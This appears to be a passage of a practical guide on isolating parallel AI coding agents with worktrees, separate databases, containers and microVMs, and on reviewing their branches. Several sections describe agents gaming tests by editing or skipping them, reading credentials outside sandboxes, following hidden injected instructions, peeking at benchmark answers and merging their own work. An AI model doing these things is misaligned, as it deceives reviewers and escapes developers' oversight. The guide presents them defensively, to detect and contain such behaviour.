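Fixed slots are probably best for a few worktrees on one computer. Hashing needs a collision check. If agents rename or switch branches, hashing the directory path is more stable than hashing the branch name.

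Browsers share cookies between all ports of one host, so if the developer logs in to the shop on port 3010 and then on port 3020, the second login can replace the first. portree avoids this with a proxy that forwards requests and gives each branch its own host name, such as `feature-auth.localhost:3000`.

### How Microsoft's Aspire separates runs

Aspire is Microsoft's tool for starting an application made of several services with one command. *Scaling AI Agents with Aspire* (Dresher, 2026) describes an example application with a PostgreSQL database, a Redis cache, a message queue and three programs. The application started normally in the first worktree but failed in the second because Aspire's dashboard and supporting services tried to use the same four ports as the first copy.

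Dresher wrote scripts that find four free ports, start Aspire on them and save the port numbers in a settings file. The coding agent also had to connect to Aspire to read logs and check which services were running, but its configuration contained a fixed port. Dresher therefore added a proxy that reads the settings file and forwards the agent's requests to the current port. With several agents, each worktree needs its own settings file, because a shared file would connect every agent to whichever copy of Aspire started last.

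Dresher hoped that Microsoft would build this into Aspire. Three months later, Microsoft's *Running Multiple Instances of an Aspire AppHost Without Port Conflicts* (2026) announced a new option:

```
aspire run --isolated
```

Each isolated run gets random free ports and its own store for secrets, such as database addresses and passwords. One run might use ports 15234 to 15236 and another 22891 to 22893. Services look up each other's addresses while running, so the application's code needs no changes. Microsoft's agent setup command also installs instructions to use `--isolated` in worktrees.

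Two runs with separate stores for secrets can still change the same tables if both stores contain the address of the same external database.

The developer can find the right copy to stop by running `aspire ps`, which lists each running application with its path, process ID and dashboard address (Microsoft, 2026).

### Temporary files, process IDs and container names

Programs often write temporary files to `/tmp`, which all worktrees share. In one of the runs that Li and colleagues examined, Claude Code was rebuilding clog-cli, a command-line program, with several sub-agents. Two of them each deleted and recreated `/tmp/t1` to hold test data. The Markdown sub-agent had already prepared its data when the JSON sub-agent replaced the directory, and it continued with the wrong data without noticing.

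A worktree wouldn't have prevented this, because both sub-agents used the same absolute path. `mktemp -d` does, by creating a directory with a new name each time:

```
work=$(mktemp -d)
```

Many programs put their temporary files in the directory set by `TMPDIR`, so a different `TMPDIR` for each worktree separates most of these files. It has no effect on a command that names `/tmp/t1` directly. The earlier help-page example also uses a fixed path, `/tmp/unfinished.patch`, so two tasks prepared at once could overwrite each other's patch.

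In another run, Li and colleagues saw a sub-agent replace the system's Git program, and other commands then used the modified version. Temporary directories don't help with this, but restricting where the agent can write does.

A process-ID file stores a running server's process ID so that a stop command can find the server. If every copy of the shop uses `/tmp/shop.pid`, a second server may refuse to start because the file exists, or it may overwrite the file. If it overwrites the file, the first agent's stop command will end the second agent's server. A relative path such as `.tmp/shop.pid` gives each worktree its own file.

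Docker Compose starts a group of containers from one file and identifies the group by a project name, which by default comes from the directory's name. The worktrees `shop-rounding` and `shop-search` therefore get different project names, unless the Compose file or a copied `.env` sets the same name for both. If they share a name, starting the shop in one worktree can replace the other's containers, and running `docker compose down -v` in one can delete the other's database. Giving each worktree a different `COMPOSE_PROJECT_NAME` prevents this, but Piechowski notes that containers, networks and volumes with fixed names can still overlap, and so can published ports.

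Changing a database container's port can leave a developer or an application using the wrong database. The documentation for daft, another worktree tool, describes a developer who moves one PostgreSQL container to port 5433, forgets which worktree uses which port, and three days later is tracing a bug in the wrong database. MITRE's *Multi-Project Port Registry* lists two variables that must match, one for the port the container publishes and one for the port the application connects to. If an agent changes only the first, the application may connect to another worktree's database.

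### Two agents changing one database

A database's schema defines its tables and columns. Developers usually change the schema with migrations, which are scripts they commit with the code. A migration tool runs each script once and records the run in the database.

Suppose the shop's `products` table has a `price` column and both agents use the local database `shop_dev`. The rounding agent decides to store prices in whole cents and writes this migration:

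```
ALTER TABLE products ADD COLUMN price_cents integer;
UPDATE products SET price_cents = round(price * 100);
ALTER TABLE products DROP COLUMN price;
```

The search agent wants to speed up searches by price:

```
CREATE INDEX products_price ON products (price);
```

Each migration works on its own. On the shared database, this can happen:

1. The rounding agent runs its migration, and its tests pass.
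2. The search agent runs its migration and gets `column "price" does not exist`, although the code in its worktree still uses that column.
3. The search agent changes its migration and its queries to use `price_cents`. Its tests now pass.
4. The developer rejects the rounding branch and merges the search branch. The search migration fails on every other database, because no merged migration creates `price_cents`.

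Deleting the rounding branch may make it harder to restore the `price` column in `shop_dev`, because the script that undoes the migration was on that branch. If both agents had numbered their migrations 42, a tool that records only the number would have skipped the search migration, treating it as already done.

thinslice (2026), a tool that gives each worktree its own database server, describes the same kind of failure from half-applied migrations. One agent is partway through changing the schema when another runs its tests, which then fail for no reason visible in its code.

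With separate databases, the search agent would have kept its `price` column and its original migration. Two migrations can still conflict when the developer merges both branches, but each agent has tested its own migration against the schema its branch uses.

### Ways to give each task its own data

| Method | Setup time | Extra disk space | Closeness to real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| New database with migrations and sample data | seconds to minutes | small | real structure, invented data |
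| Separate PostgreSQL schema in one database | similar | small | same, with some parts shared |
| Copy of a PostgreSQL template | depends on size, or under a second as a clone | full copy, or only changes as a clone | same as the template |
| Copy of an SQLite file | time to copy the file | full copy | same as the original file |
| Branch of a hosted database | seconds | only changes | same as the parent |

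A new database is the simplest choice if the migrations run quickly. Running them from scratch also tests whether the branch contains every migration it needs. The search branch in the example would have failed that test before the merge.

PostgreSQL also uses the word "schema" for a named group of tables inside a database. A developer who doesn't have permission to create databases can give each task its own schema instead. The connection's `search_path` setting determines which schemas PostgreSQL searches for a table. If the setting is `task_search, public` and a table is missing from `task_search`, PostgreSQL uses the one in `public` without warning. A query that names `public.products` also uses the shared table.

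SQLite keeps a whole database in one file, so each worktree can have a copy as long as the settings use a relative path. Copying the file with `cp` while a program is writing to it can produce a damaged or incomplete copy. SQLite's own backup command is safer:

```
sqlite3 ~/shop/dev.db ".backup 'dev.db'"
```

If the live shop runs on PostgreSQL, an SQLite copy is a weaker test because the two databases accept somewhat different commands.

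Separate databases can still share one server. Piechowski shares a server to avoid running a full set of services for each worktree, but restarting it interrupts every worktree using it. Branches that need different PostgreSQL versions can't share a server, and Piechowski suggests a separate server for destructive migrations and for tests that reset the whole server.

### Copying a PostgreSQL template

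PostgreSQL can create a database as a copy of another, called the template. The developer prepares the template once and copies it for each task:

```
createdb shop_template
export DATABASE_URL=postgres://localhost/shop_template
scripts/migrate
scripts/load-sample-data
unset DATABASE_URL
psql postgres -c "ALTER DATABASE shop_template ALLOW_CONNECTIONS false"

createdb --template=shop_template shop_rounding
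createdb --template=shop_template shop_search
```

According to PostgreSQL's *CREATE DATABASE*, the copy fails if anyone else is connected to the template when it starts, and nobody can open a new connection to the template until it finishes. The developer's everyday database is a poor template because a running copy of the shop stays connected to it. The `ALLOW_CONNECTIONS` line blocks connections to `shop_template`, so the developer has to reverse it temporarily to apply new migrations.

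The copy also omits settings and permissions that apply to the database as a whole. By default, any PostgreSQL login can connect to a new database. If the developer has blocked this on the template with `REVOKE`, the setup script has to repeat the command for every copy. Otherwise an agent with its own restricted login could open another task's database.

By default, PostgreSQL copies the template database block by block, which is efficient for small databases. In a test by the PostgreSQL blog boringSQL, copying a 6 GB database with 50 million rows took 67 seconds on fairly slow storage.

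PostgreSQL 18 added a faster method for file systems that support copy-on-write. The developer sets `file_copy_method = clone` in the server's configuration and adds `--strategy=file_copy` to `createdb`. The new database then shares disk blocks with the template until either database changes them. In boringSQL's test, the copy took 212 milliseconds.

Disk use grows as the agent writes, by somewhat more than the size of its edits, because the file system copies whole blocks. In the file that boringSQL examined, 160 KB was no longer shared after 20 rows changed. PostgreSQL still reports the full 6 GB for each database, so its size figures don't show the saving.

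Cloning works on ZFS, suitably configured XFS, and APFS, the usual file system on Macs. It saves nothing on ext4, which many Linux computers use. Hosted PostgreSQL services usually don't let customers change the cloning setting.

### Branches of a hosted database

Some hosted services offer copy-on-write copies, which they call branches. Neon, a PostgreSQL service, describes a branch as an isolated copy of current or past data. Changes on the branch don't affect the original database. Each branch has its own connection address, which goes in the worktree's `.env` file. The developer can reset a branch to match its parent, for example after a failed migration.

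Neon says that creating a branch takes seconds even for a large database. In Neon's storage example, a 50 GB database has ten branches, and each branch writes 200 MB:

50 + 10 × 0.2 = 52 GB

Ten full copies would add 500 GB. Databricks describes branches in its Lakebase service that work in much the same way.

*BranchBench* (2026), a benchmark of database branching for AI agents, compared Neon with Dolt, a database that stores its history somewhat like Git. Neon added almost no overhead to reads and writes, but it was 25 times slower than Dolt at creating branches and 1,500 times slower at switching between them. Dolt's reads were 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. Neon's slowness matters less for an agent that keeps one branch for a whole task, since it rarely switches. Dolt's fast switching is more useful to an agent that tries many versions of the data in quick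 succession.

A branch of the live database lets agents test with realistic data, and *Neon Branch-per-Worktree* credits this with exposing bugs that invented data doesn't. The branch can also contain customers' names and addresses, and when an agent reads those rows, the harness normally sends them to the model's provider. To avoid this, the developer can create a Neon branch that has the schema but no data, and fill it with invented customer records.

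### Redis and queues

Many applications use Redis, a fast data store, for cached results, login sessions and queues of background jobs. Using separate PostgreSQL databases doesn't isolate any of this data.

If the rounding agent's server calculates a price and caches it under the key `price:17`, the search agent's server finds the same key and shows the new price, even though its own code would round differently. A shared queue can cause worse problems. If both agents run a worker, a program that takes jobs from the queue, the search agent's worker may take the rounding agent's job, run it with the search agent's code and write the result to the search agent's database. The rounding agent then keeps waiting for a result that never arrives.

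Redis offers three levels of separation:

- **A prefix on each key**, such as `rounding:price:17`. This works only if all code uses the prefix, including code in libraries.
- **A numbered database.** Redis has 16 by default, and the address `redis://localhost:6379/1` selects number 1. `FLUSHDB` clears only the current database, but an agent that runs `FLUSHALL` clears them all. Live messages sent with Redis's publish and subscribe commands also reach every numbered database.
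- **A separate Redis process** with its own port. Nothing is shared, and for a small test cache the extra memory is usually modest.

With the slot scheme, Redis can be service 3, so `shop-rounding` uses port 3013:

```
redis-server --port 3013 --save ""
```

The last option stops Redis from saving its data to disk. Other queue systems need separate queue names or a separate server for each task.

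### Filling in the setup script

The earlier `scripts/setup-worktree` had a placeholder for the port and database name. These lines replace the placeholder and the line above it:

```
mkdir -p .tmp ~/.shop-slots

if [ ! -f .env ]; then
  slot=1
  until mkdir ~/.shop-slots/$slot 2>/dev/null; do
    slot=$((slot + 1))
  done
  port=$((3000 + 10 * slot))
  name=$(basename "$PWD" | tr -c 'a-z0-9\n' '_')

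  createdb --template=shop_template "$name"
  createdb --template=shop_template "${name}_test"

  {
    cat .env.example
    echo "PORT=$port"
    echo "REDIS_URL=redis://localhost:$((port + 3))"
    echo "DATABASE_URL=postgres://localhost/$name"
    echo "TEST_DATABASE_URL=postgres://localhost/${name}_test"
    echo "COMPOSE_PROJECT_NAME=$name"
  } > .env
fi

export TMPDIR="$PWD/.tmp"
```

`mkdir` fails if the directory already exists, so two scripts running at once can't take the same slot. The script creates a second database for tests because test suites often empty their database before they start. If the script runs again in the same worktree, it finds the `.env` file and keeps the existing settings.

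The project also needs `.tmp/` in its `.gitignore`. `.env.example` shouldn't set any of the five variables that the script adds, and the script's `unset` line should include them. Redis has to be running before the tests start. PostgreSQL shortens database names to 63 bytes, so two long directory names with the same beginning could produce the same database name.

Piechowski recommends testing a setup script by running it in two worktrees at once. The developer starts both servers, runs both test suites, removes one worktree's services and checks that the other still works.

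`git worktree remove` doesn't stop servers, drop databases or free the slot. A matching cleanup script has to do this before the worktree is removed, while it can still read the names from `.env`. It should stop the shop first, because PostgreSQL normally won't drop a database that has open connections.

### Effects that remain after a branch is gone

Suppose the agent working on discount codes writes a feature that emails the codes to customers, then runs it as a test. If `.env` contains the real mail password and the database is a branch of the live one, customers receive the emails. The developer can delete the Git branch, the worktree and the database, but the emails have already arrived and some people may try to use the codes.

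Cloud resources can also outlast the branch that created them. Terraform, for example, creates servers and other resources from files in the repository and keeps a record of them, called its state. If two worktrees share a state, the search agent might add a server that isn't in the rounding agent's files. Running `terraform apply` in the rounding worktree would then delete that server, because Terraform makes the resources match the files. Each task needs its own state and resource names, and someone has to delete the resources when the task ends.

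Teams often have a shared staging service, a copy of the application for trying out changes before release. An agent that edits products there changes what colleagues see, and rejecting its branch doesn't undo those edits.

Test doubles, which are local stand-ins for outside services, prevent many of these effects. For example, a local mail server can store messages without sending them, so the agent can check their text and recipients. But a double may accept a request that the real service would reject, so it's worth running a final check against the provider's test mode, if it has one.

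Restricted credentials, recommended earlier for the `.env` file, also protect against calls that the developer didn't expect, because their limits apply whether the agent runs a command, a test or a script it has just written. A read-only cloud account, for example, lets an agent preview Terraform's changes without applying them. On staging, a separate account for each task makes that task's data easier to find and delete.

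If a task needs a real change, the developer can require approval before the call. In Claude Code, these rules ask before the agent runs `terraform apply` or `terraform destroy`:

```
"ask": ["Bash(terraform apply *)", "Bash(terraform destroy *)"]
```

Like the earlier rules, these match only the text of a command, so any other Terraform command that changes something needs its own rule. If an agent runs `pytest` and a test sends an email, Claude Code won't prompt for approval before the email is sent. Approval rules therefore suit commands whose names show what they do, while calls made inside a program need a test double or restricted credentials.

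The developer should keep a log of approved calls outside the worktree, with the time, the service and the ID of whatever the agent created or changed. If the developer later rejects the branch, the log shows which resources to delete and which payments to refund.

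## When a task needs a clone, a container or a separate machine

The setup script gives each worktree its own port and database, but nothing forces a program to use them, because every worktree belongs to the same user on the same computer. Stronger boundaries take more work to set up, so the choice depends on what a task could damage.

A full clone is a second copy of the repository with its own `.git` directory. A container is a group of processes that has its own files and network ports but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the developer's computer (the host). A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. A cloud machine is a computer in a provider's data center.

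| | Worktree | Full clone | Container | MicroVM | Cloud machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working files | separate | separate | separate | separate | separate |
| Branches, stash, hooks | shared | separate | separate | separate | separate |
| System-wide packages | shared | shared | separate | separate | separate |
| Ports and local databases | shared | shared | separate | separate | separate |
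| Login files in the home directory | shared | shared | separate | separate | separate |
| Outgoing network access | open | open | usually open | depends on the tool | depends on the service |
| Kernel | shared | shared | shared | separate | separate |

The last three columns apply when the agent works in its own clone and the developer has mounted nothing from the host. Mounting makes a host directory available inside the container or microVM, so the agent can use whatever is in it.

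A clone is enough when a task could damage Git's own records, for example by rewriting history or cleaning up old branches. It also suits projects with submodules (repositories nested inside another). Git's manual calls worktree support for submodules incomplete and recommends against multiple checkouts of such projects.

```
git clone ~/shop ~/shop-cleanup
cd ~/shop-cleanup
git remote set-url origin "$(git -C ~/shop remote get-url origin)"
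git fetch origin
```

Without the third command, `origin` would be the main checkout, and a push would go there instead of to GitHub.

### Startup time and disk space

Zhao (2026), in *Aegis OS*, timed several ways of copying a project with 1,000 files and 78 MB of data:

| | macOS (APFS) | Linux (btrfs) | Linux (ext4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git worktree add` | 125 ms | 57 ms | 64 ms |
| `git clone --local` | 382 ms | 69 ms | 107 ms |
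| Copy-on-write copy, without `.git` | 99 ms | 9.7 ms | not supported |

The worktree and the clone each took up 78 or 79 MB, while the copy-on-write copy took less than 1 MB. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang et al., 2026) criticizes worktrees for duplicating every file, whether or not the agent changes it. The duplication hardly matters at 78 MB, but it would for a game with 50 GB of artwork.

A local clone needs little more space than a worktree because Git normally uses hard links for the stored history. Upsun, which sells cloud environments, calculates that five clones of a 500 MB repository take 2.5 GB, but that figure applies to clones downloaded from a server. `git clone --shared` reads the history directly from the original repository instead of linking to it. If the original repository later deletes commits that the clone needs, the clone becomes corrupt. According to Git's manual,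 running `git repack -a` in the clone removes this dependency.

Docker's agent sandboxes are microVMs. The first start downloads an image, and later starts take seconds, according to Docker. Upsun says its cloud environments take minutes to start. Each new container or machine may also need its packages installed, which can take longer than starting it.

### Preventing accidents and containing an agent

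A worktree keeps an agent's accidental mistakes in its own directory, provided the agent follows its instructions and uses relative paths. It can't contain an agent that acts outside its task, perhaps because a web page it read contained hidden instructions. A worktree is an ordinary directory under the developer's account, so a command run in `shop-rounding` can delete `~/shop-search` or upload an SSH key. The harness checks described earlier catch some of these commands. In Anthropic's 2026 evaluations, models still used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened test sandbox.

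Developers of coding agents haven't settled on one isolation boundary. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of agents' source code, found that five agents run every command in a Docker container as their main safety measure, while the approaches of the rest vary widely.

Zhao tested a sandbox similar to those in Claude Code and Codex. It limits commands but lets them edit the developer's files directly. It blocked three directories that often hold keys, including `~/.ssh`. That stopped six of ten attempts to read credentials, but the other four succeeded because they targeted files it did not block, such as `.npmrc` and `.git-credentials`. All ten attempts to send a token to an outside server worked with the network on, and none worked with it off. Zhao's own system stopped every attack, but Zhao also designed the attacks, so this is weak evidence that it would stop others.

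The credential result is a good reason to hide the whole home directory instead of listing the secrets to hide. A container does this unless the developer mounts the directory. Network access is harder to restrict, because an agent inside the container has to reach its model. Docker's sandboxes send outgoing connections through a proxy on the host, which allows only approved addresses. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, the proxy also adds API keys to requests after they leave the microVM. A malicious program inside therefore can't copy those keys, though it could probably still make requests at the developer's expense.

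Two common conveniences weaken the boundary. Some developers mount the host's Docker socket in a container so that the agent can start other containers. The agent can then start one that mounts any directory on the host. Docker's microVMs avoid this by running a separate Docker Engine inside each one, but they forward the host's SSH agent by default. The private key stays on the host, but any program in the microVM can use it to log in to a server or push to a repository that accepts the key.

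### Why a worktree breaks inside a container

Developers often try mounting a worktree in a container. If they mount `shop-rounding` at `/work`, its `.git` file still points into `/home/dev/shop`, which doesn't exist in the container, so Git commands in `/work` fail with a "not a git repository" error.

A Bitcoin Core contributor got this error when running the project's code checks in Docker from a worktree. In the resulting discussion, *qa* (2024), another contributor explained that the container gets only the source directory, and a worktree isn't complete without the repository it came from. An agent can still edit files in the container without the repository, while the developer runs Git on the host. Docker's *Use Git with sandboxes* suggests this arrangement for developers who prefer to handle Git themselves.

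Worktrees made inside a container also fail on the host. The blog post *Claude Code* (2026) describes worktrees whose links start with `/workspace`, a path that Git on the Windows host can't resolve. White notes in *worktree*, a change to Git, that repairing the links inside the container breaks them outside it.

One remedy is to mount the shared `.git` directory and the worktree at the same paths that they have on the host:

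```
docker run --rm -it -u "$(id -u):$(id -g)" \
  -v /home/dev/shop/.git:/home/dev/shop/.git \
  -v /home/dev/shop-rounding:/home/dev/shop-rounding \
  -w /home/dev/shop-rounding shop-dev bash
```

`shop-dev` is an image with the shop's tools, and `-u` keeps new files from belonging to root. Git now works, but the agent can write to every branch, the stash and the hooks, and those hooks also run on the host. `shop-search` isn't visible inside the container, so if the agent runs `git worktree prune`, Git treats that worktree as missing and deletes its records, including its index. Running `git worktree lock ~/shop-search` on the host first prevents this.

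Relative links remove the need for identical paths. Flutter's *docs(docker): add FAQ for using git worktrees* gives a command to run on the host:

```
git config --global worktree.useRelativePaths true && git worktree repair
```

The link becomes `../shop/.git/worktrees/shop-rounding`, which works wherever the two directories keep the same relative positions. The container still needs the shared `.git` directory, with the same risks. Developers often mount the common parent to provide it, but in this example the parent is the home directory, which contains login files, so mounting the two directories separately is safer. The container also needs Git 2.48 or later, because older versions won't open repositories with relative worktree links. White (2024) added a marker that blocks those versions so that they wouldn't delete records of worktrees whose links they can't read.

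The third remedy is to clone the repository inside the container, which leaves no shared Git records to damage. Docker's clone mode does this in a microVM:

```
cd ~/shop
sbx run --clone --name rounding claude .
git fetch sandbox-rounding     # later, in another terminal
```

The agent commits to its own clone, and the developer fetches the branch and reviews it on the host. Fetching works only while the sandbox is running, and removing the sandbox deletes any commits that nobody has fetched or pushed. Clone mode also mounts the original directory read-only, including files that Git ignores, so the agent can still read `.env`. An older version of Docker's *Usage* describes a mode that created worktrees on the host; the current documentation describes clone mode instead.

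Docker warns that an agent can also change files outside a mounted directory through hard links inside it. A `node_modules` folder that pnpm filled on the host normally contains many such links. Installing the packages in a clone inside the microVM avoids this.

### A benchmark that used worktrees instead of containers

In *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used worktrees to test coding agents on 314 tasks. For each task, an agent had to update a Java project's tests after a code change. They write that worktrees were much lighter than a container per project while "achieving equivalent isolation for our purposes".

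This seems a reasonable way to keep tasks from interfering with each other. The projects were mostly libraries, such as the HTML parser jsoup, whose tests rarely need a database or a fixed port. Maven, the build tool, puts its output inside each project's directory. The agents were prompted not to commit, so they had little reason to change shared branches.

The worktrees were weaker at hiding the answers. Shang and colleagues describe the shared object store as read-only, but Git doesn't enforce that, and an agent can read every commit in the store. It probably included the developers' own test updates, which served as the correct answers. The only safeguard was an instruction in the prompt not to look at later commits. The best agent identified the affected tests with an F1 score of 49.4% (F1 accounts for both missed tests and false alarms), so copying can't have been common. But a more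 capable or less obedient agent might have looked at the later commits.

*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) describes a stricter setup for a similar problem. Before each run, the harness replaces the history with a single commit, deletes all other refs and logs, and removes the old objects, so the agent can't recover the answer from Git.

Shang and colleagues also supply a Docker image so that others can repeat the experiment with the same tools, which worktrees alone don't provide.

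### Three worked choices

A worktree is enough for a documentation fix, such as an agent correcting the return policy on the shop's help page. The developer can skip most of the setup script because the task needs no packages, database or `.env` file. Leaving out `.env` also avoids making another copy of the passwords. The most likely mistake is a wrong sentence, which a container wouldn't prevent.

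**A change with a database migration.** The rounding agent's migration replaces `price` with `price_cents`. A worktree with its own database, copied from the template, is usually enough, but other state has to match the database. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) argues that branching a database is necessary but not sufficient, because an agent also uses files, caches and running programs. For example, if the shop cached a price of 12.50 before the migration, the new code may read it as 12 cents even though the database is correct. Whenever the agent resets the database, it should also clear the task's Redis server and restart the shop.

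A microVM is better if the migration needs another PostgreSQL version or changes roles that apply to the whole server. PostgreSQL, Redis and the shop can all run inside it, and removing it deletes them together. To look at the result, the developer forwards a port:

```
sbx ports shop-migration --publish 8080:3000
```

The shop must listen on `0.0.0.0`, because Docker can't forward traffic to a server that listens only on `127.0.0.1`. No boundary on the developer's computer protects the live database if the agent has the database password and can reach the database over the network.

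An agent may also want to try two versions of a migration from the same running state. Docker can't copy a running container, so the agent has to restart everything for each version. Guo and colleagues built a container system that can copy one, cutting the time to duplicate a chip-design session from 86.5 seconds to about one second. The shop probably restarts quickly enough not to need this.

**Code from an untrusted source.** A stranger offers a payment plug-in, and the developer wants an agent to test it. Installing its packages or running its tests can execute the stranger's code, and its documentation could contain instructions aimed at the agent. A worktree offers no protection here, and an ordinary container still shares the host's kernel. A microVM with no host directory is a better choice:

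```
sbx create --name plugin-test claude
sbx run --name plugin-test
```

Leaving out a path in the first command keeps the developer's files out of the microVM. Before starting, the developer should turn off SSH forwarding, choose the "Locked Down" network setting and allow only the addresses that the test needs. The agent then downloads the plug-in inside the microVM and tests it with invented customers and no real payment key.

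A cloud machine also keeps the code off the developer's computer. Docker's *Cloud sandboxes* can't mount host directories, and they don't receive credentials saved for local sandboxes. They expire after one hour by default, according to Docker's *Use cloud sandboxes*. The service deletes any it can't resume, so the developer should save results before the sandbox expires.

With either machine, the safest result to bring back is a written report or a patch that the developer reads as text. If files come back, Docker recommends treating them like a pull request from an untrusted contributor. Build files and editor settings can run commands as soon as someone builds or opens the project, so the developer needs to read them before doing either.

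## Reviewing a task's changes and discarding rejected work

An agent's work normally reaches the developer as a branch, whether the agent worked in a plain worktree or a microVM. The developer can accept the branch, return it to the agent with corrections, or reject it.

### Reading the changes

The review starts in the agent's worktree, where these commands show everything the agent left behind:

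```
cd ~/shop-rounding
git fetch origin
git status --short --ignored
git log --oneline origin/main..HEAD
git diff --stat --merge-base origin/main
git diff --merge-base origin/main
```

`git status` comes first because a diff leaves out files that Git doesn't track. Lines that start with `??` list untracked files, which may include a module that the new code imports but the agent forgot to add. Lines that start with `!!` list ignored files. These are mostly packages and build output, but sometimes include a data file that the code needs, like `discount_rates.csv` in the earlier example.

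`git log` lists the commits that the branch adds. The last two commands compare the worktree with the merge base, first as a list of files and then line by line. They include edits to tracked files that the agent hasn't committed. A pull request and `git diff origin/main...fix-rounding` show only committed work. If that diff differs from the worktree diff, the agent has left part of its work uncommitted.

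For the rounding fix, the list of files might be:

```
 help/returns.html     |  2 +-
 pricing.py            | 14 +++++++++-----
 tests/test_pricing.py |  4 ++--
```

The developer expected changes to `pricing.py` and its tests, but not to the help page. A list of expected files, written before the task starts, makes unexpected changes easy to spot. The developer should also read any changes to scripts, build files and dependency lists before the next step, which runs them.

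Large changes are the most common obstacle to review. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those who answered the question, 47% said they encountered changes that were too large at least half the time. Since colleagues began writing code with AI, 60% said this had become more common and 13% said it had become less common. If an agent's diff is too long to read properly, the developer can ask the agent to split it into smaller branches before reviewing it.

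A well-written description is weak evidence that a change works. In the same survey, developers said that descriptions lacked context less often than before, but that authors were more often unable to explain their own changes. Newman and colleagues interviewed one person whose team merged an AI-written fix and only then noticed that it solved its problem but broke the way nearly everyone viewed their mail. The developer therefore has to check what else uses the changed code, because the diff alone doesn't show this.

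### Running the tests in a clean checkout

Tests that pass in the agent's worktree may depend on untracked files, uncommitted edits or a package that the agent installed by hand. A fresh worktree contains only what the branch would deliver:

```
git worktree add --detach ../shop-review fix-rounding
cd ../shop-review
scripts/setup-worktree true
```

The setup script normally starts an agent after running the tests, but here it runs `true`, which does nothing. If the tests fail here but pass in `shop-rounding`, the branch is probably missing something.

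The review runs the agent's code with the developer's own permissions. If the agent worked in a sandbox because its inputs were untrusted, the review should run in one too.

The result covers this branch alone. Whether it works together with other tasks' branches needs a separate test of the combined code.

### Checking whether the agent changed the tests

An agent can make a failing test pass by correcting the code or by changing the test. In the list above, two lines of `tests/test_pricing.py` changed. If a test that expected 12.5 cents to round to 13 now expects 12, and the task didn't ask for a new rounding rule, the agent has probably changed the test to match its own mistake.

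Running the old tests against the new code shows this. In `shop-review`:

```
base=$(git merge-base origin/main HEAD)
git restore --source="$base" -- tests
uv run --locked --env-file .env pytest
git restore -- tests
```

The first `git restore` returns the whole `tests` directory to its state at the merge base and removes any test files that the agent added. The second brings the agent's version back. Every old test that now fails should fail because of a change the task description asked for. For example, if the agent was told to make the rounding function require a currency, it is acceptable for old tests that call it without one to fail.

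A quick reverse check is also useful. The developer restores the old `pricing.py` and runs the agent's new tests. At least one should fail. If they all pass, they don't test the fix.

Agents can weaken tests without touching the `tests` directory. A setting in `pyproject.toml` can exclude a file from the test run, and a change to the CI configuration can skip the tests altogether. Searching the diff for words like `skip`, `xfail` and `ignore` is a quick way to find such changes.

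### Accepting, returning or rejecting

A branch is ready to accept when it does what the task asked, passes the tests in a clean checkout, and contains only changes the developer can explain. The developer should send the rounding fix back because of the changed test and the unexplained edit to the help page.

Returning a task to the agent works best when the errors are specific. The developer gives the agent the failing test's output or the line in question, and the agent adds commits to the same branch. If the developer tags the reviewed commit with `git tag reviewed-rounding fix-rounding` before the agent continues, `git diff reviewed-rounding fix-rounding` later shows only the new changes. The tests still have to run again on the whole branch.

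If the agent chose the wrong approach, starting over often takes less work than making a long series of corrections. One developer told Newman and colleagues about coaching a code author's agent through review comments, but the agent still failed. A developer can instead reject the branch and start a new one from the current main branch, with an instruction that rules out the failed approach.

### Keeping an agent from merging its own work

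Review can't keep unwanted changes out of the main branch if the agent merges them before the developer has looked at them. An agent with permission to push could run `git push origin fix-rounding:main`, which would update the team's main branch directly.

Branch protection, a rule on the hosting service (such as GitHub), prevents this by rejecting direct pushes to a chosen branch and accepting changes only through pull requests that meet certain conditions. Usually, a person must have approved the latest version and the tests must have passed on the server. Because the server enforces the rule, no command on the developer's computer can get around it, whereas a permission rule in the harness only matches the text of a command.

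The protection depends on which account the agent uses. If the agent uses the developer's login, the server treats them as the same user, so the agent may be able to approve a colleague's pull request or turn the rule off. A separate account that can push branches but can't approve, merge or change settings avoids this. It also helps a developer who works alone, because GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests. If the agent's account opens the request, the developer can approve it.

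A pull request can also change the checks it has to pass, since the files that define them are usually in the repository. Many services can require a named person's approval for changes to those files. Branch protection doesn't cover the local `main` branch, but a bad merge there does little harm until someone pushes it.

Organizations disagree about whether a person has to approve every change. Newman and colleagues note that guidelines from the security organization OWASP and from Debian, a version of Linux, require human review of all pull requests. The software company StrongDM instead instructs its agents that humans must not review code.

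### How much difference review makes

Geng and Neubig tried three sets of instructions for CAID, their system of one manager agent and several engineer agents, on eight Python libraries:

| Instructions | Tests passed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| The manager reviews each engineer's code in every round | 60.2% | 3,689 s |
| Engineers check their own code | 55.1% | 2,244 s |
| All agents prioritize speed | 54.0% | 1,909 s |

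In CAID, manager review scored 5.1 points higher than self-checking but took 64% longer. Telling agents to hurry cut the time by 15% and lowered the score by about one point. CAID's engineers normally test their code before committing it, so the manager's review was an additional check.

Geng and Neubig call this a development-stage result, and the 5.1 points could be partly due to chance. One of the eight libraries was minitorch, where two CAID runs described earlier differed by 25.6 points. A difference that large on one library changes the eight-library average by 3.2 points. The reviewer was also a language model, so the experiment provides little evidence about review by people.

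The best evidence on human review comes from a mid-sized software company that pushed its developers to use AI. In June 2025, its technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. The total number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

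| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Nearly all of the decline in human review was in reviews with written comments. People still approved about half of all pull requests without comment. Because the volume of pull requests tripled, there were about three times as many of these approvals, or twice as many per reviewer.

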